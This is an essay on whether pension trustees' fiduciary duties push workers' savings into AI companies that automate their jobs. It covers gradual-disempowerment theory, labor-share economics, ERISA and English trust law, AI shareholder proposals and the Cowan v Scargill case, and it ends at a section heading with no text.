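# Fiduciary law, pension capital and human welfare when AI replaces labor

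## Gradual disempowerment and the duties of people who invest for others

A fiduciary is someone legally bound to manage money or property for another person's benefit. Pension trustees are fiduciaries, and so are most of the professional managers who invest retirement savings. They must put the members' interests ahead of their own, and they must invest competently. Courts have mostly taken "interests" to mean financial interests, meaning a good return for the risk and a pension paid on time. People have long asked whether money invested on that basis can hurt the same members in other parts of their lives. Artificial intelligence makes this question harder, because a fund may now earn its returns from businesses that need very few workers.

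A 45-year-old insurance claims handler might earn $55,000 a year and have $110,000 in her pension fund, a tenth of it invested in the company whose AI system will soon do her job. If the insurer replaces her department with that system and the AI company's shares double, her pension would gain $11,000, about ten weeks of her lost salary. Her trustees would have broken no rule, and on the usual reading of their duties they would have done well.

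The law may have compelled the trustees to buy those shares, or it may only have allowed them to. It may also have made little difference, since another investor could have provided the money and she would have lost her job anyway.

### Why the economy has needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the fear behind this picture in its most general form. The paper uses this term for a process in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any AI system seizing power.

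"Gradual Disempowerment" starts its economic argument from the observation that markets don't inherently promote human welfare. It argues that markets serve people because people do the work and then spend the wages. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, so most of what the economy does is work by humans for other humans. In the paper's example, the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply coffee act mostly out of self-interest, but the coffee still reaches the customer because she can pay for it with money she earns by doing work that somebody needs.

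Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as arithmetic, and left people the more complicated ones, such as deciding what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues suppose that AI can take over this judgment as well. Wages would then no longer be households' main source of money, and businesses would depend less on households as customers. Households would also lose the ability to apply pressure through strikes and boycotts, because strikes work only when employers cannot easily replace the strikers, and boycotts work only when businesses need the customers' money.

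Investors have good reasons to move money toward AI-substituted production, in which AI does work that people were formerly paid to do. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers that run it, so firms built around AI can grow faster. Employers must pay payroll taxes and comply with minimum wage and safety rules for human workers, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may decide more slowly than its rivals and lose business to them. Expecting a job to disappear also hastens its automation, because neither employers nor students have much reason to pay for training in it. Investors' preference for better returns is enough to drive this shift, even if nobody wants people to lose out.

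The loss then spreads to politics, because governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil revenue show that a government can become less responsive to its citizens when it does not need their taxes, and the same might happen in a state funded by taxes on AI profits. Redistribution would help with incomes, but it would also leave households dependent on a state that needed them less than before.

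Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable, living on shares, benefits or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford.

Pension funds matter most to the milder outcome because they are one of the main ways ordinary workers own capital. The authors doubt that ownership protects anyone for long. They cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The parallel is imperfect because an aristocrat had to decide to sell land and buy railway shares, whereas a fund that tracks the stock market buys the new companies automatically once they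 list.

Kulveit and colleagues bring in the law by quoting Leggett, who says that under lax regulation a company may be "legally obliged to do harm to human welfare" when its shareholders stand to gain. Leggett's claim is about companies, and extending it to the pension funds that own them requires a further legal argument. That argument could fail even if the economics were entirely right.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the scenario for including only feedback that reinforces the danger and leaving out the people who would object. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organize more effectively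 than weavers could. Jedlička also objects to the assumption of a uniform, global rollout. The European Union has stronger job protection and social insurance than the United States, and China's government controls deployment directly, so the same technology could have quite different effects in each.

This is a serious criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it does much less to weaken the underlying account of incentives. Jedlička allows that some paths may end in roughly the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that events could follow their scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. Some of the historical cases are also discouraging, since the machine-breakers mostly lost. It seems fairest to treat gradual disempowerment as a tendency that prevails where nobody resists it effectively. Workers who own capital together are obvious candidates to resist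 it, and fiduciary law determines whether their trustees may do so on their behalf.

### The labor share and the elasticity of substitution

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and land. How the labor share changes as capital accumulates depends on how easily firms can substitute capital for labor, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms use 2% more capital per worker. As capital accumulates, the labor share falls if the elasticity is above 1 and rises if it is below 1.

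In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel illustrate the low-elasticity case with two examples. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. And if a few families own all the wells in a desert and keep digging until it becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so far that the families together earn less than before, while everyone else gains.

Now imagine a small economy that produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of machines 40. The machines quadruple in number while the workforce stays the same. With a standard production function that holds the elasticity constant, the results, in rounded figures, are these:

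| Elasticity | Output | Workers receive | Owners receive | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 143 | 122 | 20 | 86% |
| 1 | 174 | 104 | 70 | 60% |
| 2 | 196 | 84 | 112 | 43% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 220 | 60 | 160 | 27% |

The table is based on the rule that when the number of machines per worker rises by a factor m, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income changes by a factor of m^((σ−1)/σ), where σ is the elasticity. For σ = 0.5 and m = 4, that factor is a quarter, and the owners end up with half their old income despite having four times the machines. For σ = 2 and the same m, the factor is two.

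Workers' total pay does not fall in any row. At an elasticity of 2, they earn 40% more than at the start but receive a much smaller share, and the disempowerment argument depends on that shrinking share. But the table covers only the accumulation of machines. When a new machine takes over a job outright, the people who did it can lose pay even while workers as a group gain.

Past evidence points to the upper rows of the table. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* explains that most estimates put the elasticity well below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labor, at least in the United States. They claim that AI would move the economy down the table.

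*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models where that movement ends. Restrepo, a Yale economist who disclosed a seat on the AI company Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every economically valuable kind of work if it has enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy and food, is a bottleneck, meaning that growth stalls without more of it. Other work, such as live performance or hospitality, is supplementary. Firms in the model eventually automate all the bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would stall growth.

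In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the stock of computing power, H is all human skill expressed as the computing power needed to replace it, and A converts computing power into output. This is the bottom row of the table. Each worker earns the value of the computing power she saves. The labor share is H/(Q + H), and since Q grows while H stays put, it goes to zero and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

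Restrepo's rough figures suggest that the limit is still some way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. Several billion human brains, at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second each, have at least a thousand times that capacity. He cites a long-run estimate for computers of 10^54, far more than all those brains combined.

In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always separate from the AI economy and produce as they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least what they would earn that way. The proof depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the separate group has to compete with the AI economy for it, which is how Kulveit and colleagues arrive at their severe outcome. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because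 AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

The best reason to doubt a vanishing labor share is that people may go on wanting things made or done by other people. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell illustrates this objection with an example in which machine-made goods can yield at most ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one. The labor share still climbs toward 100%, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that spending more on them is pointless, while a concert by human musicians stays scarce. Trammell doubts that the real future will look like this. Other things, such as minerals and beaches, will also stay scarce. Governments and companies may use any amount of machine output to compete militarily or commercially. And a concert takes up an evening that the listener could spend on something else, which in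 a rich automated economy might be much better entertainment. These arguments vary in rigor, as he acknowledges. Still, the arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1% of US output today, so they could sustain the labor share only if people greatly changed what they buy.

If income does move from wages to capital, who owns the capital matters a great deal. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022. They add that much of the new value arises in private firms, which large investors can invest in more easily than small savers can. That weakens the reassuring point about funds that buy the whole market, since the index doesn't include private companies.

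### What the employment data show so far

US workers' share of output was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*. AI cannot explain most of the decline, because most of it came before the current AI systems existed. GDN Online, a Gulf news site, named weaker unions and globalization among the older causes. Kulveit and colleagues, using a different data series, describe the US labor share as stable at around 60% for over a century, but on the Bureau's measure that stability ended some time ago.

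The Main Street Independent (2026) reports a still lower figure in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, with pay and benefits measured against gross domestic income. This is a separate Commerce Department measure with a different denominator, so the gap between the two figures does not show a three-point drop in three months.

Employment records give more direct evidence of AI's effect on jobs, and the effect they show is narrow. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll data on millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy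 institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that studies of this kind combine occupational employment records with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI or use of it. Exposure estimates what AI could do in a job, so part of the gap may come from something else that affected the same occupations at the same time. On present evidence, the 45-year-old claims handler is safer than a 23-year-old graduate who hoped to be hired alongside her. The case for worrying about the claims handler rests on the models and on how fast AI is improving.

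### Who is a fiduciary, and what the duties are

In an English occupational pension scheme, the trustees hold legal title to the fund and must use it for the members. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector retirement plans. It defines fiduciaries by what they do, so anyone who has discretionary control over a plan or its assets, or who gives the plan investment advice for a fee, is a fiduciary. Fiduciaries usually include a committee of the employer's managers, who select the investments or, in a 401(k) plan, the funds employees can choose from. They also include an outside asset manager who runs a portfolio for the plan. A mutual fund manager does not become a plan fiduciary under ERISA merely because the plan bought shares in the fund. Other federal law governs mutual fund managers.

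ERISA does not cover state and city pension funds. Boards of trustees, often a mix of officials and elected employee representatives, run these funds under state constitutions and statutes. Many of these laws borrow ERISA's wording.

The duty of loyalty is the duty to act only in the beneficiaries' interest. Section 404(a) of ERISA requires fiduciaries to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries". Their only purpose must be to provide benefits and to pay the plan's reasonable expenses. In England the duty comes from case law. Lord Justice Millett called loyalty "the distinguishing obligation of a fiduciary" in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew*, a 1996 case about a solicitor. Regulations from 2005 also require pension trustees to invest in the best interests of members and beneficiaries, and in their sole interest where interests may conflict.

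The duty of prudence concerns competence. ERISA requires the care, skill and diligence of a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters", which in practice means a knowledgeable investor. It separately requires fiduciaries to diversify. The traditional English test, from the 1880s, is the care an ordinary prudent person would take when investing for others whom they felt morally bound to provide for. The 2005 regulations focus on the security, quality, liquidity and profitability of the portfolio as a whole. Under either system, a court examines how the fiduciary reached the decision, using what was known at the time, and does not infer prudence or a breach from the investment's return alone.

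The terms "interest" and "best interests" don't settle whether the claims handler's job counts. ERISA leaves less room to count it than English law does, because it ties loyalty to the purpose of providing benefits. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial benefits such as retirement income. The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, has changed its guidance on the matter more than once. Even a purely financial reading is open to interpretation. Some investors argue that a fund with holdings across the whole economy has a financial stake in the harm one company does to the others.

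A broader reading has its own difficulty, because members want different things. The fund also pays her retired colleague, who is 75, has no job to lose and wants the AI shares to go up. Trustees must treat both fairly, and accepting lower returns to protect employment takes money from him to help her.

### What the law requires, permits or forbids

A law requires an investment choice if a fiduciary who chose otherwise would be in breach, forbids a choice if making it would be a breach, and permits all others. Many choices are permitted because prudence is mainly a standard for how people decide. Two careful trustees can study the same AI company, and one may buy shares while the other declines because the price looks too high, without either being in breach.

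A rule that forbids trustees to give up returns to save jobs does not require them to buy shares in the company that will eliminate those jobs, though arguments about fiduciary law and AI easily confuse the two. The rule only removes one reason for refusing to buy. If the shares also look like the best investment available, removing that reason may be enough to settle the matter, but the decision then rests more on the expected return than on the law. Trustees also don't always dare to do what the law permits. Those who fear a lawsuit, or whose consultants compare them with other funds every quarter, may copy everyone else and never find out how much the law allows.

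The answer can also depend on whether a fund is deciding where to invest, what to sell or how to vote, three choices that people tend to conflate.

When a fund buys existing shares on a stock exchange, its money goes to the previous owner rather than the company. The fund finances a business when it buys newly issued shares or bonds, or commits capital to a private fund that builds data centers. A trustee's refusal to provide this new money has the most direct effect on AI-substituted production, though another investor may provide it instead.

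When a fund sells its shares in a company, another investor buys them, the company carries on as before, and the fund loses its vote. The legal risk comes from the fund's own returns, because a fund that excludes a large part of the market is less diversified and may underperform.

Trustees can vote a fund's shares without moving its money. Shareholders elect directors and vote on proposals, such as one asking a company to report on the jobs it expects to automate, and large shareholders also press their views on management in private. US regulators treat the right to vote as an asset of the plan, so the duties of loyalty and prudence apply to voting too, but a single vote costs little and any loss from it is hard to prove. The claims handler's trustees might therefore be forbidden to turn down the AI company's shares to protect her job, but free to turn them down as overpriced. Once they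 own the shares, they might also be free to vote for the report if they think it would help them judge the company's prospects.

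## Pension funds as owners of AI companies: their holdings, votes and demands

The trustees of the claims handler's pension fund may never have decided to buy the AI company's shares. Many pension funds invest through index funds, which hold shares in every company in a market index in proportion to its market value. Suppose an index consists of AI companies worth $300 billion and other companies worth $700 billion. A pension fund that invests $1 million in the index holds $300,000 of AI shares. If those shares double in value while the others stay the same, its AI stake grows to $600,000, or 46% of the investment, without anyone buying more shares.

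The trustees' actual decision was to track the index. Fiduciary law favors that choice but does not require it. Index funds are diversified and charge low fees, and members would struggle to sue trustees whose returns match the market's. But people investing their own savings, who owe nobody a duty, also buy index funds for their low fees and diversification.

### Which routes bring AI companies new money

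Index funds mostly buy existing shares, so they bring AI companies little new money. A company does raise new money when it first sells shares to the public. But SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, has urged pension fiduciaries to be careful about the recent and planned offerings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its page *Artificial Intelligence* gives a financial reason: investors have historically lost money by buying shares at or soon after a company's first offering. In October 2026, SOC also asked three banks handling Anthropic's offering to postpone it.

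Pension funds also commit money to private equity and venture capital funds, which buy stakes in unlisted companies, and to private credit funds, which lend to businesses. A venture fund might finance a startup that automates insurance claims. A credit fund might lend to a data center developer, which pays the interest from a technology company's rent. Some union pension funds have used private funds to invest in replacing their own members. Trustees or the managers they hire must choose these investments themselves because no index determines them.

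The largest technology companies also pay for data centers out of their own earnings. That is shareholders' money too, since the board could have paid it out as dividends, but no pension trustee has to approve the spending. Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta could not stop it even if they all voted together. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts the founders' share of the votes at 52.9% at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, although they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value.

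### What regulators told trustees in 2026

On October 22, 2026, the Pensions Regulator, which supervises workplace pension schemes in the UK, published guidance on AI investments that trustees may not know they have. Professional Pensions, in *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026), reported the regulator's concern that schemes' money is more concentrated than it looks. A scheme might own Alphabet through a share fund, lend to a data center developer through a credit fund and hold shares in an electricity company that expects to supply the data center. All three investments could lose value together if demand for AI disappoints, even though they are of different kinds.

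Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* reports that the regulator expects trustees to add up their direct and indirect AI exposure across the whole portfolio and test how it would fare in a severe but plausible market fall. Trustees should check whether their diversification would still work if assets that usually move separately fell together. They should also question their advisers and managers about this, then take action that suits the scheme's circumstances.

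Prudence can therefore justify selling AI investments as well as buying them, and trustees who reduced a large AI holding for these reasons would be protecting pensions. But the regulator is worried about AI investments failing. None of its five expectations deals with what happens to members if the investments succeed, which is the subject of the disempowerment argument.

In Actuarial Post's *Recent AI developments*, Andrew McCollum and Sanjay Joshi of the pension consultants Hymans Robertson write that AI could matter to a scheme if its members lose their jobs, and that it could affect the employer covenant, meaning the employer's ability and willingness to keep funding the scheme. They don't develop the point, and AI could either strengthen or weaken the covenant. An insurer that replaces its claims department with AI may become more profitable and better able to pay the pensions it has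 promised, so trustees who looked only at the covenant might welcome the job losses.

The US Labor Department proposed a rule in March 2026 that could send more retirement savings into private funds. It applies to the investment menus of 401(k) and similar plans. The proposal followed an August 2025 executive order on "alternative assets", a category that includes shares and loans that do not trade on public exchanges, as well as stakes in infrastructure projects. Shares in an unlisted AI lab and a private loan to a data center developer would both qualify.

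ERISA already allows 401(k) plans to offer such assets, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *DOL Proposes Rule on Fiduciary Duties for Selecting 401(k) Plan Investment Options* (2026). The Labor Department says it wants to reduce the regulatory burdens and the risk of lawsuits that have deterred fiduciaries. Under the proposal, a fiduciary choosing an investment for the menu would have to consider six factors: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, a suitable benchmark and complexity. She would have to determine, for example, that members could get their money when they needed it, but she could accept some assets that are hard to sell if the expected return justified them. Courts would then presume that she had acted prudently and give her judgment "significant deference". This protection would cover only the original selection. Plaintiffs often allege that fiduciaries failed to monitor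 an investment afterwards, and the department plans to issue separate guidance on monitoring.

The rule would not require any plan to offer a private fund, and the department describes it as neutral between types of asset. If it leads plans to put more money into AI, it will do so by removing a legal deterrent. This fits poorly with the theory that fiduciary law drives savings into AI, because in 401(k) plans the fear of breaching the duty of prudence has helped to keep savings out of the private funds that supply AI companies with new money.

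### The AFL-CIO's proposals and the votes on them

Under Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a pension fund that owns shares in a company and meets certain conditions can have a proposal included in the papers the company sends out before its annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may decline to act even if a majority votes in favor. A company may leave out a proposal that concerns its ordinary business, which includes hiring and dismissing staff, unless the proposal raises a wider question of social policy.

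The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, began filing AI proposals for the 2024 proxy season. Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien count six in *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*. The federation asked Apple, Comcast, Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery to report on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed, and Amazon to create a board committee on AI and human rights. Apple and Disney tried to exclude the proposal as ordinary business. SEC staff rejected their argument in January 2024, finding that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters", CIO Dive reported. Disney and Comcast then promised to disclose more, and the AFL-CIO withdrew its proposals at both companies.

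The table sets these proposals beside later ones that bear on workers or on returns.

| Season | Company | Who filed | Request | Main concern | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Netflix | AFL-CIO | Report on AI use and ethics | Mixed, including layoffs | 43.3% |
| 2024 | Apple | AFL-CIO | Report on AI use and ethics | Mixed, including layoffs | 37.5% |
| 2024 | Warner Bros. Discovery | AFL-CIO | Report on AI use and ethics | Mixed | Over 20% |
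| 2024 | Chipotle | Teamsters union | Report on AI, automation and the workforce | Workers | 10–20% |
| 2026 | Walmart | United for Respect | Report on AI, automation and the workforce | Workers | 4.95% |
| 2026 | Amazon | Not named | Worker-oriented AI advisory council | Workers | 0.001% |
| 2027 | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | SOC Investment Group | Report on the return on AI spending | Returns | No vote yet |

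The Netflix proposal came from the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024). Index funds like these cannot sell Netflix without ceasing to track their index, but they can file proposals and vote. Netflix's board replied that the request was vague, that a report might reveal confidential plans, and that the company was exploring AI tools to assist people "rather than replace their work".

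The investor network PRI has published the shareholder proposal as *AI Transparency Report at NETFLIX, INC*. The supporting statement lists "mass layoffs due to job automation" among social policy concerns that also include biased hiring, misuse of private data and deepfakes. The filers present all of these as risks to the public and to Netflix's reputation and finances, and note that strikes and lawsuits over AI may be costly. They also state that AI should not "replace or supplant the creative work of professional writers".

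Two sets of rules probably influenced this wording. Filers have a reason to emphasize social policy because, under the SEC's ordinary-business test, a proposal about staffing alone might not reach the ballot. They also have a reason to mention money because the duties of other shareholders, such as pension trustees and fund managers, make it safer for them to support a report that bears on returns. Still, the sentence about writers plainly appeals on behalf of workers, and fiduciary law did not keep it out of a proposal filed for an investment fund, though shareholders were voting only on a report.

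### AI and jobs at Walmart and Amazon

United for Respect, a group that organizes retail workers, filed the 2026 proposal at Walmart, which employs about 2.1 million people. The group requested a report on the principles by which Walmart measures and addresses the effects of AI and automation on its workforce. The proposal's text, which appears in PRI's *Workforce Implications of Adoption of AI & Automation at Walmart, Inc*, mentions the risk of deskilling and wage inequality. It also criticizes an algorithmic system that Walmart introduced in October 2025 to set annual raises for hourly employees, which had been based on length of service. But it defines "the key question" for shareholders as how well Walmart manages the risks and opportunities, and says the report would give a better view of whether the AI strategy creates long-term value.

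Ava Williams, an overnight worker at a Walmart in Spokane, argued for the proposal at the annual meeting, saying that AI-driven standards were causing "injuries, burnout, and high turnover" (Carrier Management, 2026). It received 4.95% of the votes (Walmart, 2026). The Walton family owns close to half of the company, so support among other shareholders may have been about twice that, which is still very low.

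United for Respect, a campaign group that owes no duty to pension members, also justified the proposal it filed in terms of shareholder value. Its own legal duties therefore cannot explain that choice. It may have chosen those terms because of the duties of the funds it needed to persuade, or simply because most shareholders want to make money. The law would matter more if a fund wanted to vote for a proposal because it would save its members' jobs, but had to find another reason.

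The proposal for a worker-oriented council at Amazon received 0.001% of the vote. Even "anti-ESG" proposals, which attack companies' climate and diversity policies, averaged about 1.6% in 2026, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026). The Amazon result was more than a thousand times lower, which suggests that something unusual happened, perhaps in how the proposal reached the meeting. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, treats the result as a sign that shareholders don't like to override the board, but that conclusion seems too strong.

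Average support for AI proposals of all kinds fell from 22.6% in 2024 to 14.7% in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proxy Season Highlights* (2025). Mishra, using a different count, reports a fall from 10.4% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026. He suggests several reasons for the wider decline in support for environmental and social proposals, including more prescriptive requests, better company disclosure and investors' fear of a political backlash.

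Much of the latest fall in average support for AI proposals may come from a change in which proposals were put to a vote, since support for those repeated from the year before changed little. At Amazon, a request for a report on data centers and emissions targets received 20.1% in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026. Over the same period, support for a request about the data used to train AI went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta.

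The raw figures also understate support at founder-controlled companies. If Alphabet's founders voted all their shares against the training data proposal, the 12.3% in favor amounts to about 26% of the remaining votes. IPE reported that Morningstar made a similar adjustment for 15 AI proposals from the 2024 and 2025 proxy years and found average support of 30%. Institutional investors seem willing to ask companies about AI but have shown less interest in asking about jobs.

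The AFL-CIO itself now seems to give priority to other issues. Its preliminary list of key votes for the season, from May, contains 17 shareholder proposals, none of them on AI and jobs (AFL-CIO, 2026). The list includes the Walmart proposal on immigration policy but not the one on automation on the same ballot. Fiduciary law can hardly explain this omission, since a report on immigration policy is no more relevant to investment returns than one on automation.

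SOC Investment Group's proposals for the 2027 season are entirely about returns. On November 30, 2026, it announced filings at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking each to disclose its revenue from AI products and the revenue it would need to earn a competitive return on what it has invested. It says that the leading builders of data centers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars without disclosing either figure. It acknowledges on the same page that critics expect AI to displace vast numbers of workers, but it did not ask the four companies about that. A trustee could support these proposals without any legal worry. If the reports showed that AI was earning very little, investors might press for less construction, which would also slow the replacement of workers, but they would probably want more construction if returns were high.

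### The SEC withdraws from the process

Shareholders may soon find it harder to get proposals like these onto the ballot. For decades, a company that wanted to leave one out could ask SEC staff to confirm that they would not object. In February 2025 the staff issued new guidance, Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, that made it easier to exclude proposals. In November 2025 they stopped answering almost all such requests, and in August 2026 they stopped altogether, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Companies now decide for themselves whether to exclude a proposal, and a shareholder who disagrees can sue.

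On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back the development of state law on shareholder proposals. State law and each company's own governing documents would determine which proposals the company must include in its proxy materials.

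SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said that the staff's withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared". He noted that shareholders brought only six lawsuits over excluded proposals, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Mishra's figures partly support him. Companies omitted 59 of the 275 environmental and social proposals filed by June 30, 2026, or 21%, compared with 23% a year earlier. But filings had dropped by 43%, and the exclusion rate doesn't include proposals that were never filed.

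Amazon's record is less reassuring. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed to five of the exclusions, the filers withdrew three proposals, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and shareholders voted on none of them. *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups responded by urging shareholders to vote against four Amazon directors. Shareholders could still vote against directors if the SEC abolished the shareholder-proposal rule, but that is a crude option for a fund that only wants to know how many jobs the company expects to automate. Even if fiduciary law lets trustees vote for a report on this, they could not do so unless a proposal reached the ballot.

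### Would other investors supply the money anyway?

Fiduciary duty explains few purchases of AI company shares. Founders, wealthy families, small savers and foreign governments buy and hold the same shares as pension funds, and most of them have no duty to protect anyone's pension. They invest because they expect to profit. Pension funds would want that profit even if the law let them ignore it, because they have pensions to pay.

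Fiduciary law may help explain why pension funds don't refuse to invest in AI. A fund whose members mostly process insurance claims might want to avoid companies that automate claims, but the law might prevent it. How much this matters depends on how much of the withheld money other investors would replace. If the refusing funds would have supplied a share s of the new money for AI, and other investors replace a fraction r of what they withhold, total new investment falls by s × (1 − r). For example, if pension funds would have supplied 15% of the money for new data centers, all of them refuse, and others replace four-fifths of it, construction falls by 3%.

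Selling listed shares is likely to have a much smaller effect. More than 40 investors who backed a proposal on government use of Alphabet's AI in June 2026 managed $1.15 trillion between them, according to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). They directly held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of a company worth roughly $4.4 trillion. If they had sold all those shares, other investors would have bought them at nearly the same price. The same problem was central to the debate over New York City's sale of fossil fuel shares.

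Pension funds are more likely to have real influence through private funds. Few investors can lock up money for ten or fifteen years in a data center that might lose its only tenant, and those who can might demand a higher return if pension funds withdrew. Some projects would then no longer be worth building. But a single pension fund would still achieve little by withdrawing. If the claims handler's trustees had turned down the AI company and another investor had taken their place, she would have lost both her job and the $11,000, so a rule that stopped the trustees from refusing would have left her better off.

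That reasoning holds for each fund separately, but it could still produce a result that members of all the funds would want to avoid. It is also much weaker for votes, because someone else provides the money when a fund declines to buy a share, but nobody votes in place of a fund that owns the share and doesn't vote.

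## Cowan v Scargill: trustees who tried to protect the coal industry

If the claims handler's trustees were English and refused to invest in any company that automates insurance claims, a court would probably start with *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, a High Court case from April 1984. The trustees in that case wanted to keep a pension fund out of businesses that competed with its members' employer, and the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against them.

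### The mineworkers' scheme and the union's demands

The mineworkers' pension scheme held about £3 billion and had ten trustees. The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's state-owned mines, appointed five, and the National Union of Mineworkers appointed the other five, including its leader, Arthur Scargill. In 1982 the union's trustees refused to approve a new investment plan unless the fund stopped making new overseas investments, gradually sold the ones it had, and stayed out of energy businesses that competed directly with coal. They hoped this would improve the mines' prospects. The vote was deadlocked (Pensions Archive, *why do pension schemes invest?*, 2025), and the Coal Board's trustees asked the court to decide.

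The miners had good reason to fear for their jobs. The Coal Board planned to cut 20,000 jobs within a year, according to a newspaper report from the time, Papers Past's *Miners' strike call unfair, says judge*. That was about one job in nine. The hearing opened on March 26, 1984, according to ICLR's *Cowan and Others v. Scargill and Others* (1984), two weeks after Scargill called a national strike. Unlike the American union funds that have financed the replacement of their own members, the miners' trustees tried to use the fund to protect their members' jobs.

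Scargill argued the case himself. Megarry complimented his advocacy but held that the union's trustees would be in breach of trust if they insisted on the restrictions.

### Why Megarry refused

Megarry reasoned that a pension scheme exists to provide financial benefits, and that under a trust of that kind "the best interests of the beneficiaries are normally their best financial interests". Trustees must therefore seek the best return for the risk involved, whatever their own politics. A trustee who hates the arms trade can refuse to invest her own savings in it, but she must not exclude arms shares from the fund if they would serve the beneficiaries better.

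Megarry added that trustees may have to act dishonorably, though not illegally. He cited a 1950 case in which trustees had agreed to sell property but had not signed a binding contract. When a better offer arrived, they had a duty to consider it, even though they felt honor-bound to the first buyer.

Wages are also a financial interest, so this principle alone does not defeat the union's case. A working miner might gain far more from keeping his job than from a slightly better return on the fund. But many of the scheme's beneficiaries were retired miners and widows, who had no jobs in the industry to lose and had reason to want a richer fund. An MP told the House of Commons that the union's own conference had called in 1984 for the minimum pension of men who retired between 1952 and 1975 to rise by more than two-thirds (Hansard, 1985). Trustees must treat different classes of beneficiaries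 impartially, but the union's plan would have exposed the retired to a financial risk for the sake of those still at work.

Megarry also thought that any benefit to the beneficiaries was too speculative and remote. The fund was large, but he could not see how restricting its investments would noticeably change the British economy or improve the lives of the people in the scheme. This objection would apply even if every beneficiary were a working miner, because an oil company that lost the fund as a shareholder would go on selling oil.

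Megarry also did not accept that the union's trustees were acting for the beneficiaries. He found that they were carrying out union policy, despite their "mere assertions" to the contrary. Scargill had also misrepresented his legal advice. The union's own solicitors had written that trustees should seek the highest return consistent with security. Megarry remarked that "some of the most sincere people are the most unreasonable." Sincerity was no defense, because trustees must also act prudently.

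### The exception for shared moral views

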